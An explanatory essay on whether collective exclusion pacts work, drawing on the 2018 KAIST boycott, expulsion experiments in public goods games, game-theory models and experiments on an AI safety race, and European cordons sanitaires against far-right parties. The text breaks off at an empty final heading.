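# Do collective exclusion pacts against reckless AI developers or states work?

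## What an exclusion pact is and how to tell whether it works

An exclusion pact is an agreement among several actors to refuse to deal with another actor until it changes its conduct. States have made such pacts against other states, political parties against rival parties, and companies against customers. An early pact within the field of artificial intelligence (AI) lasted five days. Some people now propose that laboratories, investors, cloud providers or governments shun any developer or country that builds powerful AI systems without the precautions the pact's members consider necessary. People disagree about who counts as reckless in that sense, but we can ask whether a pact works without settling that.

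### The KAIST boycott

On 20 February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), South Korea's leading research university, and the arms company Hanwha Systems opened a joint laboratory called the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that the laboratory had four projects: a command system, navigation software for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and software for tracking objects. Jun also wrote that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms" and that AI arms would seek out and eliminate targets without human control. Jun was describing AI arms in general and did not attribute that ability to any of the four projects. Campaigners later combined this general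 description with the statement about the partners.

On 5 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of groups that want a ban on autonomous weapons, asked South Korea's foreign minister to clarify what the laboratory was for. The coalition and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, each wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell knew of no reply to either letter, according to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*. Walsh waited two weeks and then asked colleagues to sign a stronger statement.

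The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) has 56 signers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. None of the signers worked in South Korea. They declared they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST", meaning they would not visit the university, host its visitors or contribute to any research project that involved it. They would end the boycott once the president assured them that the laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

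Walsh released the letter on 4 April, and KAIST answered within hours (Taipei Times, 2018). Shin wrote that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons or "killer robots", and promised that it would do no research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The signers ended the boycott on 9 April. Their closing statement, reproduced in Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018), calls the university's commitment "swift and clear".

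It is harder to say how much KAIST gave up. Walsh thought it had made two significant concessions by renouncing autonomous weapons and promising human control. Shin, however, said that he was *reaffirming* a position. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), the university said that it had never planned such weapons and that the laboratory worked on logistics, unmanned navigation and pilot training. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, reported that KAIST would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research. The submarine stayed on the list of projects, and Walsh wondered how anyone could keep meaningful control of a vessel that cannot communicate under water. Russell thought the promise was the best result available short of KAIST repudiating the contract, and said that many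 signers wanted to monitor the university to see whether the promise meant anything.

Later events fit either reading. By June, KAIST had set up an ethics subcommittee on AI and invited Walsh to speak at a workshop (Jun, 2018, *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*). In August 2020, Hanwha Systems and KAIST's graduate school of AI signed a new three-year research agreement (Lee, *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*). Chen reports another military AI centre on the KAIST site, also with Hanwha Systems as a partner, in *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center*. None of this breaks the 2018 promise, which was about weapons that kill without human control, but it shows that the boycott did not end the partnership. The signers obtained a public commitment that they could quote back to the university.

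### The parts of a pact

KAIST was the *target* of this pact, the actor that the others exclude. The 56 signers were the pact's *members*, the actors that joined and lost visits and joint projects by refusing to work with the target. A *holdout* is an actor that could join but does not, such as an AI professor who chose not to sign the letter. In proposals about AI, the word also covers a developer that declines safety commitments its rivals have accepted, so a holdout may become the target.

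*Defection* means that a member deals with the target despite the pact. A signer would have defected by accepting an invitation to lecture at KAIST that week. *Backfilling* means that an outsider or a defector supplies what the members withhold. For example, a robotics group that had never signed might have taken over a joint project from one that had. *Coverage* is the share of what the target needs that the members control.

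Coverage explains why the signers boycotted an entire university over one laboratory. The laboratory relied on KAIST's own staff and on researchers sent by Hanwha, and the signers controlled neither. Their coverage of the laboratory's needs was close to nil, so they could not have stopped the work by staying away. But the wider university wanted foreign collaborators and a good reputation among them, and the signers controlled part of that. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists the boycott in a survey of political action by AI researchers and attributes their successes to a coherent shared culture and the bargaining power that comes from scarce talent. Both were present here, since the signers had agreed for years about autonomous weapons and a university cannot easily replace Hinton or Bengio.

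Three other arrangements resemble an exclusion pact, and Hanwha's history illustrates two of them. Its parent company, Hanwha Corporation, used to make cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. Norges Bank's *Decisions on exclusion and revoking of exclusion* records that Norway's state pension fund refused to hold the company's shares from 2008 until 2021. The fund's decision didn't depend on any other investor's, so there was no agreement to defect from. Another Norwegian investor, KLP, also excluded Hanwha Corporation in 2008 but did not readmit it until November 2025 (KLP, 2025). Members of a pact with a common condition would have been more likely to lift the exclusion together. But if each investor stays out partly because it expects the others to stay out, their separate refusals amount to a tacit pact.

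A member of an exclusion pact agrees to treat somebody else in a certain way, whether or not the target has agreed to anything. A legal ban forbids conduct and binds those who have accepted it. For example, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its 112 states parties from using, making, transferring or stockpiling the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) knows of no confirmed use by any of them since they adopted it. South Korea never joined, so the treaty does not bind it.

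An agreement to slow down also differs from an exclusion pact, because its parties restrain only themselves. For example, two AI developers might each promise to delay their next model. Their agreement becomes an exclusion pact if they also promise to cut off a third developer that refuses to delay. This distinction matters for the 2026 talks among AI companies, which a separate section covers.

### Four outcomes

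Whether a pact "works" depends on what its members wanted from it. Four outcomes deserve separate names.

- *Containment*: the target's capacity or influence ends up lower than it would have been without the pact.
- *Concession*: the target changes the conduct that the members object to.
- *Hardening*: the target becomes more extreme, more secretive or more self-reliant because the members exclude it.
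- *Rally effect*: the target gains support among voters, citizens or customers because the members exclude it.

Containment is measured against what would have happened without the pact. A company that doubles its computing power during a boycott may still be contained if it would have tripled it under open trade. Hardening and the rally effect must also be caused by the pact, so a target that turns more extreme for unrelated reasons has not hardened in this sense.

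One exclusion campaign can produce several of these results at once, as the campaign against cluster munitions did. Hanwha Corporation conceded by moving its cluster munitions business into a new company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI), in November 2020 and selling its whole stake by the end of the year. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021) accepted this as sufficient, and the Norwegian fund ended the company's exclusion. Foreign pressure seems to have contributed to the sale. Hwang's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management* reports that Hanwha first meant to keep the business in a subsidiary but sold it because of disadvantages in overseas sales. Yang's *Will the 'USFK Cluster Munitions' Support Ukraine?* links the spin-off to tighter European investment sanctions on makers of cluster munitions.

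In 2022 KDI was still developing cluster munitions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Russia's Stockpile of 'Crime Bullets'... Does Our Military Have Them Too?* The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that South Korea's defence ministry confirmed that a contractor, which it did not name, had produced some in 2024. Human Rights Watch lists the country among those with evidence of production in the year to mid-2026. The investors thus got what they wanted from their target but did little visible to contain cluster munitions production, which passed to an owner with less to lose from their disapproval.

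There is a trace of hardening in the same history. Hanwha made unguided rockets under an American licence until 2011. The Asia Business Daily reports that the American side refused to let it use the technology for a longer-range version, and the Koreans decided to develop the rockets themselves. This was one supplier's refusal, not a pact, but members of a pact have to worry about the same response. The signs at KAIST are weaker. Park noticed that the university had removed the news of the laboratory's opening from its website and had begun to call Hanwha Systems an "IT firm". This may have been a small step towards secrecy, or ordinary embarrassment.

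### Why a member stays in

Refusing to deal costs a member something, so each has a standing reason to leave. Let *g* be the profit a member would make by defecting. Let *p* be the chance that the others find out and punish it, and *F* the cost of that punishment. Let *q* be the chance that its defection breaks the pact, and *V* what the pact's survival is worth to it. A member that weighs only its expected gains and losses stays in if

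*g* < *pF* + *qV*

In words, the profit from defecting must be smaller than the expected penalty plus the expected loss from wrecking the pact.

Suppose a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, has joined a pact to exclude an AI developer. The developer offers it a contract that would bring in $100 million in profit. The provider sees a 50% chance of being caught if it accepts, which would cost it $80 million in fines and lost customers, so the expected penalty is $40 million. It also values the pact at $300 million, perhaps because it fears that a serious AI accident would hurt the whole industry, and it sees a 30% chance that its defection would end the pact, which is an expected loss of $90 million. The provider stays in the pact because the total expected loss from defecting, $130 million, is more than the $100 million profit.

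The margin for staying is thin. If a rival is already known to be selling to the developer, one more defection does little damage. If that lowers *q* to 5%, the last term falls to $15 million and the total to $55 million, so the provider leaves. One defection can set off others in this way even though nobody's principles have changed. A large membership may also reduce the last term, because one member among fifty can tell itself that its own conduct won't decide anything.

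The profit *g* also rises as members cut the target off more completely, because the target will then pay more to the first member to break ranks. In the example, the developer needs only to raise the provider's profit above $130 million. Members can counter this with audits, which raise *p*, or contractual fines, which raise *F*. Both require an organisation, which the 56 professors who signed an open letter did not have.

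The professors who signed the KAIST boycott had little reason to defect. A defector would have gained a trip or a joint paper and lost face before 55 colleagues, and the boycott had to last only five days. Companies that had to turn down large contracts for years would have much more reason to defect, so we can infer little from the KAIST boycott about whether they could hold together.

### Backfilling

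A pact can fail to contain its target even if no member defects. Suppose there are ten cloud providers, each with 100 units of computing capacity, and a developer that needs 30. Nine of them, with 90% of the market, refuse to serve it. The tenth has sold only 60 of its units, so it has 40 to spare. The developer moves there, perhaps at a higher price, and trains its model as planned. The coverage that matters is the share of the developer's need that providers outside the pact can't meet, which in this case is zero.

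Now suppose that the tenth provider has only 10 units to spare, which leaves the developer 20 short. If the developer pays enough, the tenth provider can turn away ordinary customers who use 20 units and give that capacity to the developer. Those customers can move to the other nine providers, which are willing to serve them and need little more than two spare units each to do so. The pact members' spare capacity then indirectly fills the gap that their refusal created. In the long run, the developer is limited by the total capacity of the providers outside the pact and the cost of moving customers.

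Members can close this route in two ways. They can threaten the tenth provider with a *secondary penalty*, a penalty on third parties that deal with the target, such as a refusal to do business with them too. Or they can build the pact around a *chokepoint*, an input with few suppliers and no quick substitute. The most advanced AI chips are the usual candidate. If all ten providers depend on one chip maker, that maker's refusal can matter more than refusals by nine providers.

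### Two obstacles to measurement

Counting how many past pacts succeeded would be a misleading test, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Drezner (2003) makes this argument about economic sanctions in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*. A state that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has good reason to give in before they begin, so most successes should come at the threat stage. Drezner's statistical analysis of sanctions with economic or regulatory aims strongly supported this.

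Studying only the pacts that took effect can greatly understate how often exclusion pacts work. Suppose 100 targets are threatened with exclusion and 60 give in at once. The members exclude the other 40, and 10 of those give in later. A study of only the pacts that took effect would find 10 successes in 40, or 25%, but the success rate across all 100 threats is 70%. The rates differ because the targets that were excluded had already decided that they could withstand exclusion.

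The KAIST case could be classed as either a threatened boycott or an actual one. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) calls the boycott "threatened" and reports that the university denied the charge after the magazine contacted it about the letter. Conn describes a boycott that began and then ended. A researcher compiling a list of boycotts could reasonably include or exclude the case, and the choice would change the success rate. A list of known threats may also overstate how often threats succeed, because nobody keeps good records of those that the target ignored and the signatories then dropped.

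The choice of targets creates a different distortion. Members usually exclude an actor because it is growing or already extreme, as when parties refuse to govern with a far-right rival whose vote is rising. Suppose such a target was growing by 20% a year and a pact slows it to 15%, while similar actors that were not excluded grow by 5%. Comparing the two groups suggests that exclusion added ten percentage points of growth, when it actually removed five. The same error can make exclusion appear to have hardened a target that was already extreme.

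Selection can also have the opposite effect, when members choose a target they expect to give in. KAIST depended on its international standing and says it had no plans to develop the weapons in question, so it gave up very little by promising not to. A developer whose whole business is the conduct others want stopped would give up far more.

Researchers can reduce these errors by comparing targets that were on similar paths before the exclusion began, and by counting threats of exclusion as well as pacts that took effect. To eliminate the bias from how targets are chosen, they would have to randomly assign which groups can exclude someone, which is feasible in a laboratory with volunteers playing for small sums.

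## Expulsion in laboratory games and in models of an AI race

Economists study expulsion in the laboratory with the *public goods game*. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to pay into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the members, regardless of what each paid in. The group earns the most if everyone pays in everything, but each member earns more by keeping their own money.

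In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put students at Brown University into groups of 16 and gave each student 10 experimental dollars in each of 15 periods to keep or put in a shared pot. Every dollar in the pot paid each member 20 cents, so it was worth $3.20 to the group but only 20 cents to the person who gave it. Each student earned $10 a period if nobody gave anything and $32 if everyone gave everything. A student who gave nothing while the other 15 gave everything would earn $40.

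### Voting someone out

When the students had no way to punish each other, their contributions fell from 67% of their money in the first period to 31% in the third and 8% in the last. The same students then played again with a vote after every period except the last. They saw what each member had contributed, and if at least half the group voted against someone, that person moved to a second group for the rest of the game. Members of the second group received only $5 a period. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid a fee of about one real cent. Contributions started at 83% and rose to about 98% by the twelfth period. Other students, who had the vote from the start, began at 87%, so the improvement didn't depend on having seen cooperation fail first.

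Much of the effect came from the threat of expulsion. In the sessions that began without a vote, groups later expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. The other groups played two games with the vote and expelled an average of 2.25 members in the first and 1.25 in the second, yet in periods ten to thirteen of the second game every remaining member contributed everything. Members who received some votes, but too few to remove them, usually gave more in the next period. Drezner's point about sanctions applies here too, because a count of expulsions would miss most of the effect.

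Expelled members earned little and did not reform. Each dollar contributed paid every member of a group 20 cents, so contributing made a group richer only if it had more than five members, and the second group never grew that large. Most of its members soon gave nothing and kept their $5, while someone in a fully cooperating group of 12 would have earned $24. Yet most had contributed something in the period when the others voted them out, on average just over $6 of their $10. Expulsion thus contained its targets and led members who feared it to contribute more, but it made the targets themselves contribute less.

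Pure self-interest can't explain why the students voted to expel others. Voting cost money, so a selfish player would leave it to someone else. If everyone were selfish and knew it, nobody would vote, and the threat of expulsion would deter no one. Cinyabuguma and colleagues infer that some people will pay to punish free riders. But members who contributed more tended to cast fewer votes against low contributors. Contributions fell sharply in the last period, when no vote would follow. They fall much less at the end of experiments in which players can talk to each other, which suggests that fear of expulsion had partly replaced trust.

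Expelling one member in 16 costs the others little, but *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) used groups of six, in which each expulsion cut the group's maximum earnings by a sixth. Expelled members kept their allowance but took no further part. The 96 students, recruited in Bonn, still expelled 33 participants over ten periods. Those who remained contributed more than 80% of their money after the first few periods. With the expelled counted as contributing nothing, the average was about 70%, still well above contributions in the game without expulsion. Average earnings rose too, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker when the expelled are included.

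Exclusion was permanent in both experiments, whereas an exclusion pact is meant to end when the target changes its conduct. Masclet (2003), as summarised by Maier-Rigaud and colleagues, tested temporary exclusion. Each period had a production phase followed by a social activity, and a single vote was enough to shut a player out of that period's social activity. Contributions to production rose whether or not voting cost anything, so exclusion does not have to be permanent to deter people. However, players were readmitted automatically, so the experiment did not test whether a promise of readmission would have made them reform.

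Groups may also need to maintain the threat. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could expel others only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version, they also voted after the tenth round on whether to punish those who remained, and the threat of this vote raised contributions in the rounds before it.

### Why the laboratory favours exclusion

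These games leave out most of what makes exclusion difficult elsewhere. Players saw exactly what everyone had contributed, and nobody could dispute that contributing $10 was better than contributing $2. Outsiders can't directly observe an AI developer's safety work, and experts disagree about how much of it is enough.

The group also had complete coverage, because it controlled the only pot worth sharing and the rules prevented backfilling. Members could not defect, because the computer carried out the majority's decision. The condition for staying in a pact, that a member must lose more than it gains by defecting, was therefore never tested.

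Finally, expelled players could no longer affect those who had expelled them. But an AI developer that loses its partners may keep building, perhaps with less care, and may still beat them to market or cause an accident that hurts them. To study that, we need a model in which the excluded developer stays in the race.

### A model of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents such a model. In its basic form, two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps, and each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. A SAFE developer pays a cost *c* for its precautions and moves at speed 1, while an UNSAFE developer pays nothing and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1. Each round, the two share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds.

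Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, use a simplified version of the payoffs. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a developer earns the following in each round:

| Own choice | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | *b*/2 − *c* = 1.0 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2.0 |

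During the race, a developer earns more by playing UNSAFE than SAFE, whatever its rival does. Two UNSAFE developers even earn more than two SAFE ones, since they split the same market without paying for precautions. Any incentive to play SAFE must therefore come from the end of the race. The first developer to finish wins a prize *B*, or shares it in a tie, but a winner that has played UNSAFE may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The chance of disaster is *p* for a developer that always plays UNSAFE, and proportionally lower for one that plays it only some of the time.

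Suppose the race is short, so the prize *B* matters far more than the income along the way. Two SAFE developers finish in *W* rounds and each get half the prize, or *B*/2*W* per round. Two UNSAFE developers finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so each expects (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* per round. Mutual safety is better for the pair if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 when *s* is 1.5.

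That doesn't mean developers will choose SAFE. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever earns more. Two developers of the same type each get half the prize, but when a SAFE developer meets an UNSAFE one, the UNSAFE one gets all of it. UNSAFE developers also get the prize sooner. If half the population is SAFE, SAFE developers earn more on average only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78 is what they call the dilemma zone, where developers would do better if all were safe but copying makes them all unsafe. Below 0.33, the risk of being unsafe is worth taking, at least for the developers, since the model measures welfare by their own average payoff.

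The result depends on everyone competing with everyone on equal terms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the developers on networks and found that unsafe play was much rarer when a few of them had far more connections than the rest. A regular grid, where all have the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. They suggest that governments could influence a whole field by intervening with a minority of its members.

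### How much exclusion would have to slow a developer

The payoffs also give a rough idea of how strong an exclusion pact would have to be. Suppose its members withhold chips, staff or data from an UNSAFE developer and so reduce its speed, while its SAFE rival continues at speed 1. The UNSAFE developer then earns 4*s*/(*s* + 1) per round. At its original speed of 1.5 that is 2.4, and at half that speed it is still 1.7. It would earn 1.0 per round by playing SAFE alongside a SAFE rival. For recklessness to pay no more than that, we need

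4*s*/(*s* + 1) = 1, so *s* = 1/3

The pact would have to slow the developer from one and a half times its rival's speed to a third of it, a cut of 78%. The cut is this large partly because the developer still saves the cost of precautions. In general, the required speed as a fraction of the rival's is (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b* + 2*c*), so if precautions cost 0.2 instead of 1, slowing the developer to 82% of its rival's speed would be enough. Making safety cheaper can therefore partly substitute for exclusion.

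Han and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it leaves out the final prize and the risk of disaster. Both make recklessness less attractive to a developer that the pact has slowed. In a short race with a large prize, falling even slightly behind a SAFE rival means losing the prize, so a much smaller cut might be enough. The one-third figure better fits a long race, in which developers gain mainly from what they earn along the way. It also rests on the assumption that members lose nothing by excluding a developer.

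### Punishing an unsafe rival

Han and colleagues drop that last assumption. They add a developer that always plays SAFE and slows its rival down whenever the rival has played UNSAFE, though this also slows the punisher itself. One of their examples of such punishment is refusing to share and collaborate with companies that don't follow the same principles, which is what members of an exclusion pact do.

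Punishment can work in the dilemma zone even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. If it is strong enough to stop both, punishers do better than unsafe developers throughout the zone, because two punishers who meet still finish and share the prize, while an unsafe developer that meets a punisher never finishes. With weaker punishment, punishers do better only if the risk of disaster is higher.

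Once everyone plays SAFE, however, there is nobody to punish, so punishers do no better than safe developers who never punish. The population can drift towards these non-punishers, whom unsafe developers then exploit, and the cycle starts again. An exclusion pact might decay in the same way if its members stop preparing to enforce it during a long quiet period.

Punishment leads to over-regulation when it slows the punisher a little, slows the target a lot, and is used where the risk is low. Suppose that punishing lowers the punisher's speed by 0.3, to 0.7, and an unsafe rival's by 1.0, to 0.5. The punisher then wins the race, whether or not the rival's conduct was dangerous. Punishers therefore spread even when the risk is below the 0.33 threshold, where developers as a group would gain from taking it. Members of a real pact could have the same incentive to call a competitor reckless.

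Han and colleagues also tried rewards, in which safe developers help each other go faster. Rewards did not suppress useful risk-taking, but in the dilemma zone they usually reduced unsafe play less than punishment did. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while the risk is unknown and punishment once it is clearly high. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about which case applies.

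### Commitments and those who never make them

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that works when the risk is unknown. Before the race, each of two developers can offer to commit to SAFE play, and the commitment holds only if both agree. If a developer commits and then plays UNSAFE, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. A developer that declines to commit faces no penalty.

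This scheme did better than punishing all unsafe play. At low risk, developers who openly declined to commit dominated, so useful risk-taking survived. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers committed, kept their word and punished cheats. Declining to commit gave no advantage there, because committed developers play UNSAFE against anyone who declines, so the decliner is no longer the only one cutting corners. At high risk, developers played SAFE without needing a commitment. The scheme needs effective penalties, since weak ones attract developers who promise safety and then cheat.

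It does not punish holdouts, though, the actors that never commit and that many exclusion proposals target. Members can respond to a holdout only by being as reckless as it is. In the model, that response eventually helps, because other developers see that holdouts do badly and copy someone else. In a real race among a handful of companies, the immediate result would be two unsafe developers instead of one, and there might be no time for anybody to learn from the outcome. If members shun holdouts instead, they are again punishing developers that promised nothing, and they need to know that the risk is high enough to justify it.

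### People and language models in the same race

All of this assumes that developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers play a version of the race for money, using the payoffs in the table. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. SAFE moved a player forward one step and UNSAFE one and a half. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could lose all their earnings in a setback. A player who always chose UNSAFE had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group.

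The 338 players in the main analysis chose UNSAFE 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The rival's last move did predict a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose UNSAFE were more than twice as high after the rival had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage UNSAFE play, which would count against exclusion, since a pact works by making its target fall behind. But the evidence for that effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their predictions had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in just one of their two fullest analyses. Players also could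 not slow, punish or exclude a rival, so the experiment shows how people behave in a race without a pact.

The volunteers behaved very differently from the developers in the model. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that one standard version of the model predicts 99% UNSAFE play at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. The volunteers' choices barely changed with the level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the general pattern only by assuming that players copy success weakly and often choose at random. A pact may therefore work less well than expected if its design assumes that the target will respond sharply to incentives.

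Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the race. In the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average, but its choices depended much less on what the rival had just done. The researchers sorted the games into eleven patterns and found human games in all of them, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

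These results are a reason not to test exclusion pacts on simulated companies run by language models, even though such tests would be inexpensive. Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one made it play UNSAFE 50 to 98 percentage points more often. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Whether a simulated pact held could depend more on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions than on the terms of the pact.

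## European parties that refuse to govern with the far right

In several European countries, mainstream parties refuse to govern with a far-right party, however many seats it wins. Political scientists call this kind of pact a *cordon sanitaire*, after the barriers once used to contain disease. Germans call theirs the firewall. An excluded party stays in parliament and competes with the pact's members at every election, unlike an expelled player in a public goods game.

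In a strict cordon, parties refuse to form coalitions with the far right and may also refuse to sponsor bills with it, negotiate with it or rely on its votes. Some parties follow the rule in national politics but tolerate cooperation in town councils.

*Public support for the cordon sanitaire* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2024) describes three ways in which a cordon might contain the party it excludes. The cordon keeps the party away from ministries and control of the parliamentary agenda, signals to voters that the party's positions are unacceptable, and makes a vote for the party look wasted because the party can't enter government. The parties in the cordon can keep the excluded party out of office by themselves if they have enough seats, but the other two effects depend on how voters react.

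### Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands

Mainstream Flemish parties agreed in 1989 not to work with the Vlaams Blok, an anti-immigration Flemish nationalist party that had made its breakthrough in the 1988 municipal elections. *Strategic Isolation* (Friedel, Frisch and Hagist, 2025) dates the formal use of the term "cordon sanitaire" to this agreement. The party's share of the vote for the Flemish Parliament rose from 12.3% in 1995 to 24.2% in 2004. That year Belgium's highest court upheld a racism conviction against three organisations linked to the party, which then refounded itself as Vlaams Belang. Its share fell to 15.3% in 2009 and 5.9% in 2014, then recovered to 18.5% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2024.

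No Flemish or federal government included the party during that time. The party's long rise, collapse and recovery all happened under the cordon, so the cordon alone cannot explain any of them.

The local elections of October 2024 weakened Belgium's cordon sanitaire against Vlaams Belang at the municipal level. In Ninove, the party's local list won an outright majority, so it could take power without any other party defecting. In Ranst, near Antwerp, two local lists did defect by forming a coalition with Vlaams Belang.

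Germany's firewall is aimed at the Alternative for Germany (AfD), which began in 2013 as a small party opposed to the euro. It won 12.6% of the vote in the 2017 federal election, 10.3% in 2021 and 20.8% in 2025. In January 2025, shortly before that year's election, the Christian Democrats (CDU) under Friedrich Merz proposed a non-binding motion on stricter border controls. The Bundestag (federal parliament) passed it with AfD votes. Two days later a migration bill from the CDU and its Bavarian sister party failed despite AfD support, partly because some of their own members withheld their votes. Merz continued to rule out a coalition with the AfD, but a strict cordon also forbids relying on its votes, as he had done.

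The AfD gained more support in 2026. In Rhineland-Palatinate it won 19.5% of the vote, up 11.2 points, according to osna.fm's *CDU Clinches Clear Victory in Rhineland‑Palatinate Election*. On 6 September it won 43.8% in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, up from 20.8% in 2021, as *AfD wins state election in Saxony-Anhalt* reports. The CDU, which had governed the state, fell to 17.2%.

Chatham House's *The AfD’s victory in Saxony-Anhalt marks a turning point for Germany* (2026) cites an estimate that the AfD gained 157,000 former non-voters and 83,000 former CDU voters in the state. In July, 44% of the state's voters preferred a government led by the AfD. These voters evidently did not think the firewall made voting for the AfD pointless, and they had good reason, because the party was so close to a majority.

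Dutch parties have twice shared power with Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV). In 2010 the centre-right CDA and VVD formed a minority government that relied on the votes of the PVV, which had 24 of the 150 seats. Wilders withdrew his support in 2012, and the PVV fell to 15 seats at the next election. Larger parties then kept it out of government for more than a decade. Before the 2023 election the VVD's new leader declined to rule out working with Wilders, and the PVV rose from 17 seats to 37. It entered a coalition in 2024, walked out in June 2025 and dropped to 26 seats that October.

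We'd expect the PVV's jump in 2023 if the cordon had been holding down its vote, but the recent collapse of the previous government over asylum policy also helped Wilders. The party lost seats after both its spells in or near government. But JA21 and Forum for Democracy, two smaller parties to the right of the VVD, rose from 4 seats to 16 between 2023 and 2025. The three parties together had 41 seats before the PVV governed and 42 afterwards. Governing may have damaged Wilders's party without reducing the demand for what it offered.

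### Does exclusion cost the target votes?

Friedel and colleagues summarise several comparative studies, which reached different conclusions about the effect of exclusion. Van Spanje and van der Brug (2009) found that exclusion alone had no consistent effect on votes. Van Spanje and de Graaf (2018) found that an excluded party lost support only if established parties also adopted its core policies. Pauwels (2011) considered this combination decisive in Vlaams Belang's decline.

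Excluding a far-right party while adopting its position on immigration could plausibly work, because voters who want less immigration can choose a mainstream party that promises it and can govern. If the far-right party might also join the government, those voters have less reason to settle for the mainstream one.

*The pretence of the cordon sanitaire* (Shuttleworth, Brown and Mondon, 2025) cites work by Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi, who used data on excluding and copying the far right in Western Europe from 1976 to 2017. They found no evidence that cordons are effective and little sign that mainstream parties win votes by copying the far right. Other research cited in the paper suggests that copying makes the far right look normal and increases its vote.

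The two sides may partly be measuring different things. A mainstream party that moves right might take voters from the far right but lose as many to parties on its left, so the far right would shrink without the mainstream party growing. This wouldn't explain the direct conflict over whether cordons work at all. But if exclusion helps only in combination with something else, an average across all cordons could easily show no effect.

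Friedel and colleagues conclude that a cordon marginalises its target at first but strengthens the opposition later. They examined 133 observations from six countries between 1945 and 2025, placing parties on a left-right scale according to their seats in parliament. A cordon moved the midpoint of the governing coalition 13.1% to the left, away from the excluded party. In a separate analysis, each 1% of distance between the government and the middle of parliament was associated with the opposition on the neglected side gaining about 1.3% at the next election.

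The first result is good evidence that exclusion limits the far right's influence, at least over who governs. The second is weaker evidence of a backlash, because the opposition on the neglected side can include mainstream parties as well as the excluded one. The analysis also treats each party's position as fixed, so it can't detect whether a mainstream party copies the far right. With only six countries, it is also hard to estimate how much of the pattern is due to chance.

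In a thesis, by contrast, Curry (2026) found that demographic change from immigration was associated with higher far-right support, but that the link was weaker in countries with strong cordons. The cordons may have weakened the link, or parties may find it easier to maintain a cordon where immigration causes less resentment.

Almost all research on the subject faces this problem, because parties don't choose at random whom to exclude. lmguirola, in *Thoughts on the Cordon Sanitaire*, explains that a clean experiment would need a centre-right party that kept or dropped its cordon for reasons unrelated to the far right's prospects. No such experiment exists. The nearest substitute is to compare places where the far right narrowly gained a decisive position with places where it narrowly missed one. But if a far-right party enters one town's government, people in the comparison towns hear about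 it, so those towns are affected too.

lmguirola concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and probably always will be. That seems right for the overall effect of a cordon on a party's vote over twenty years. Researchers can do better on narrower questions, such as how a signal from party leaders changes what particular voters think.

### Keeping the cordon and copying the policies

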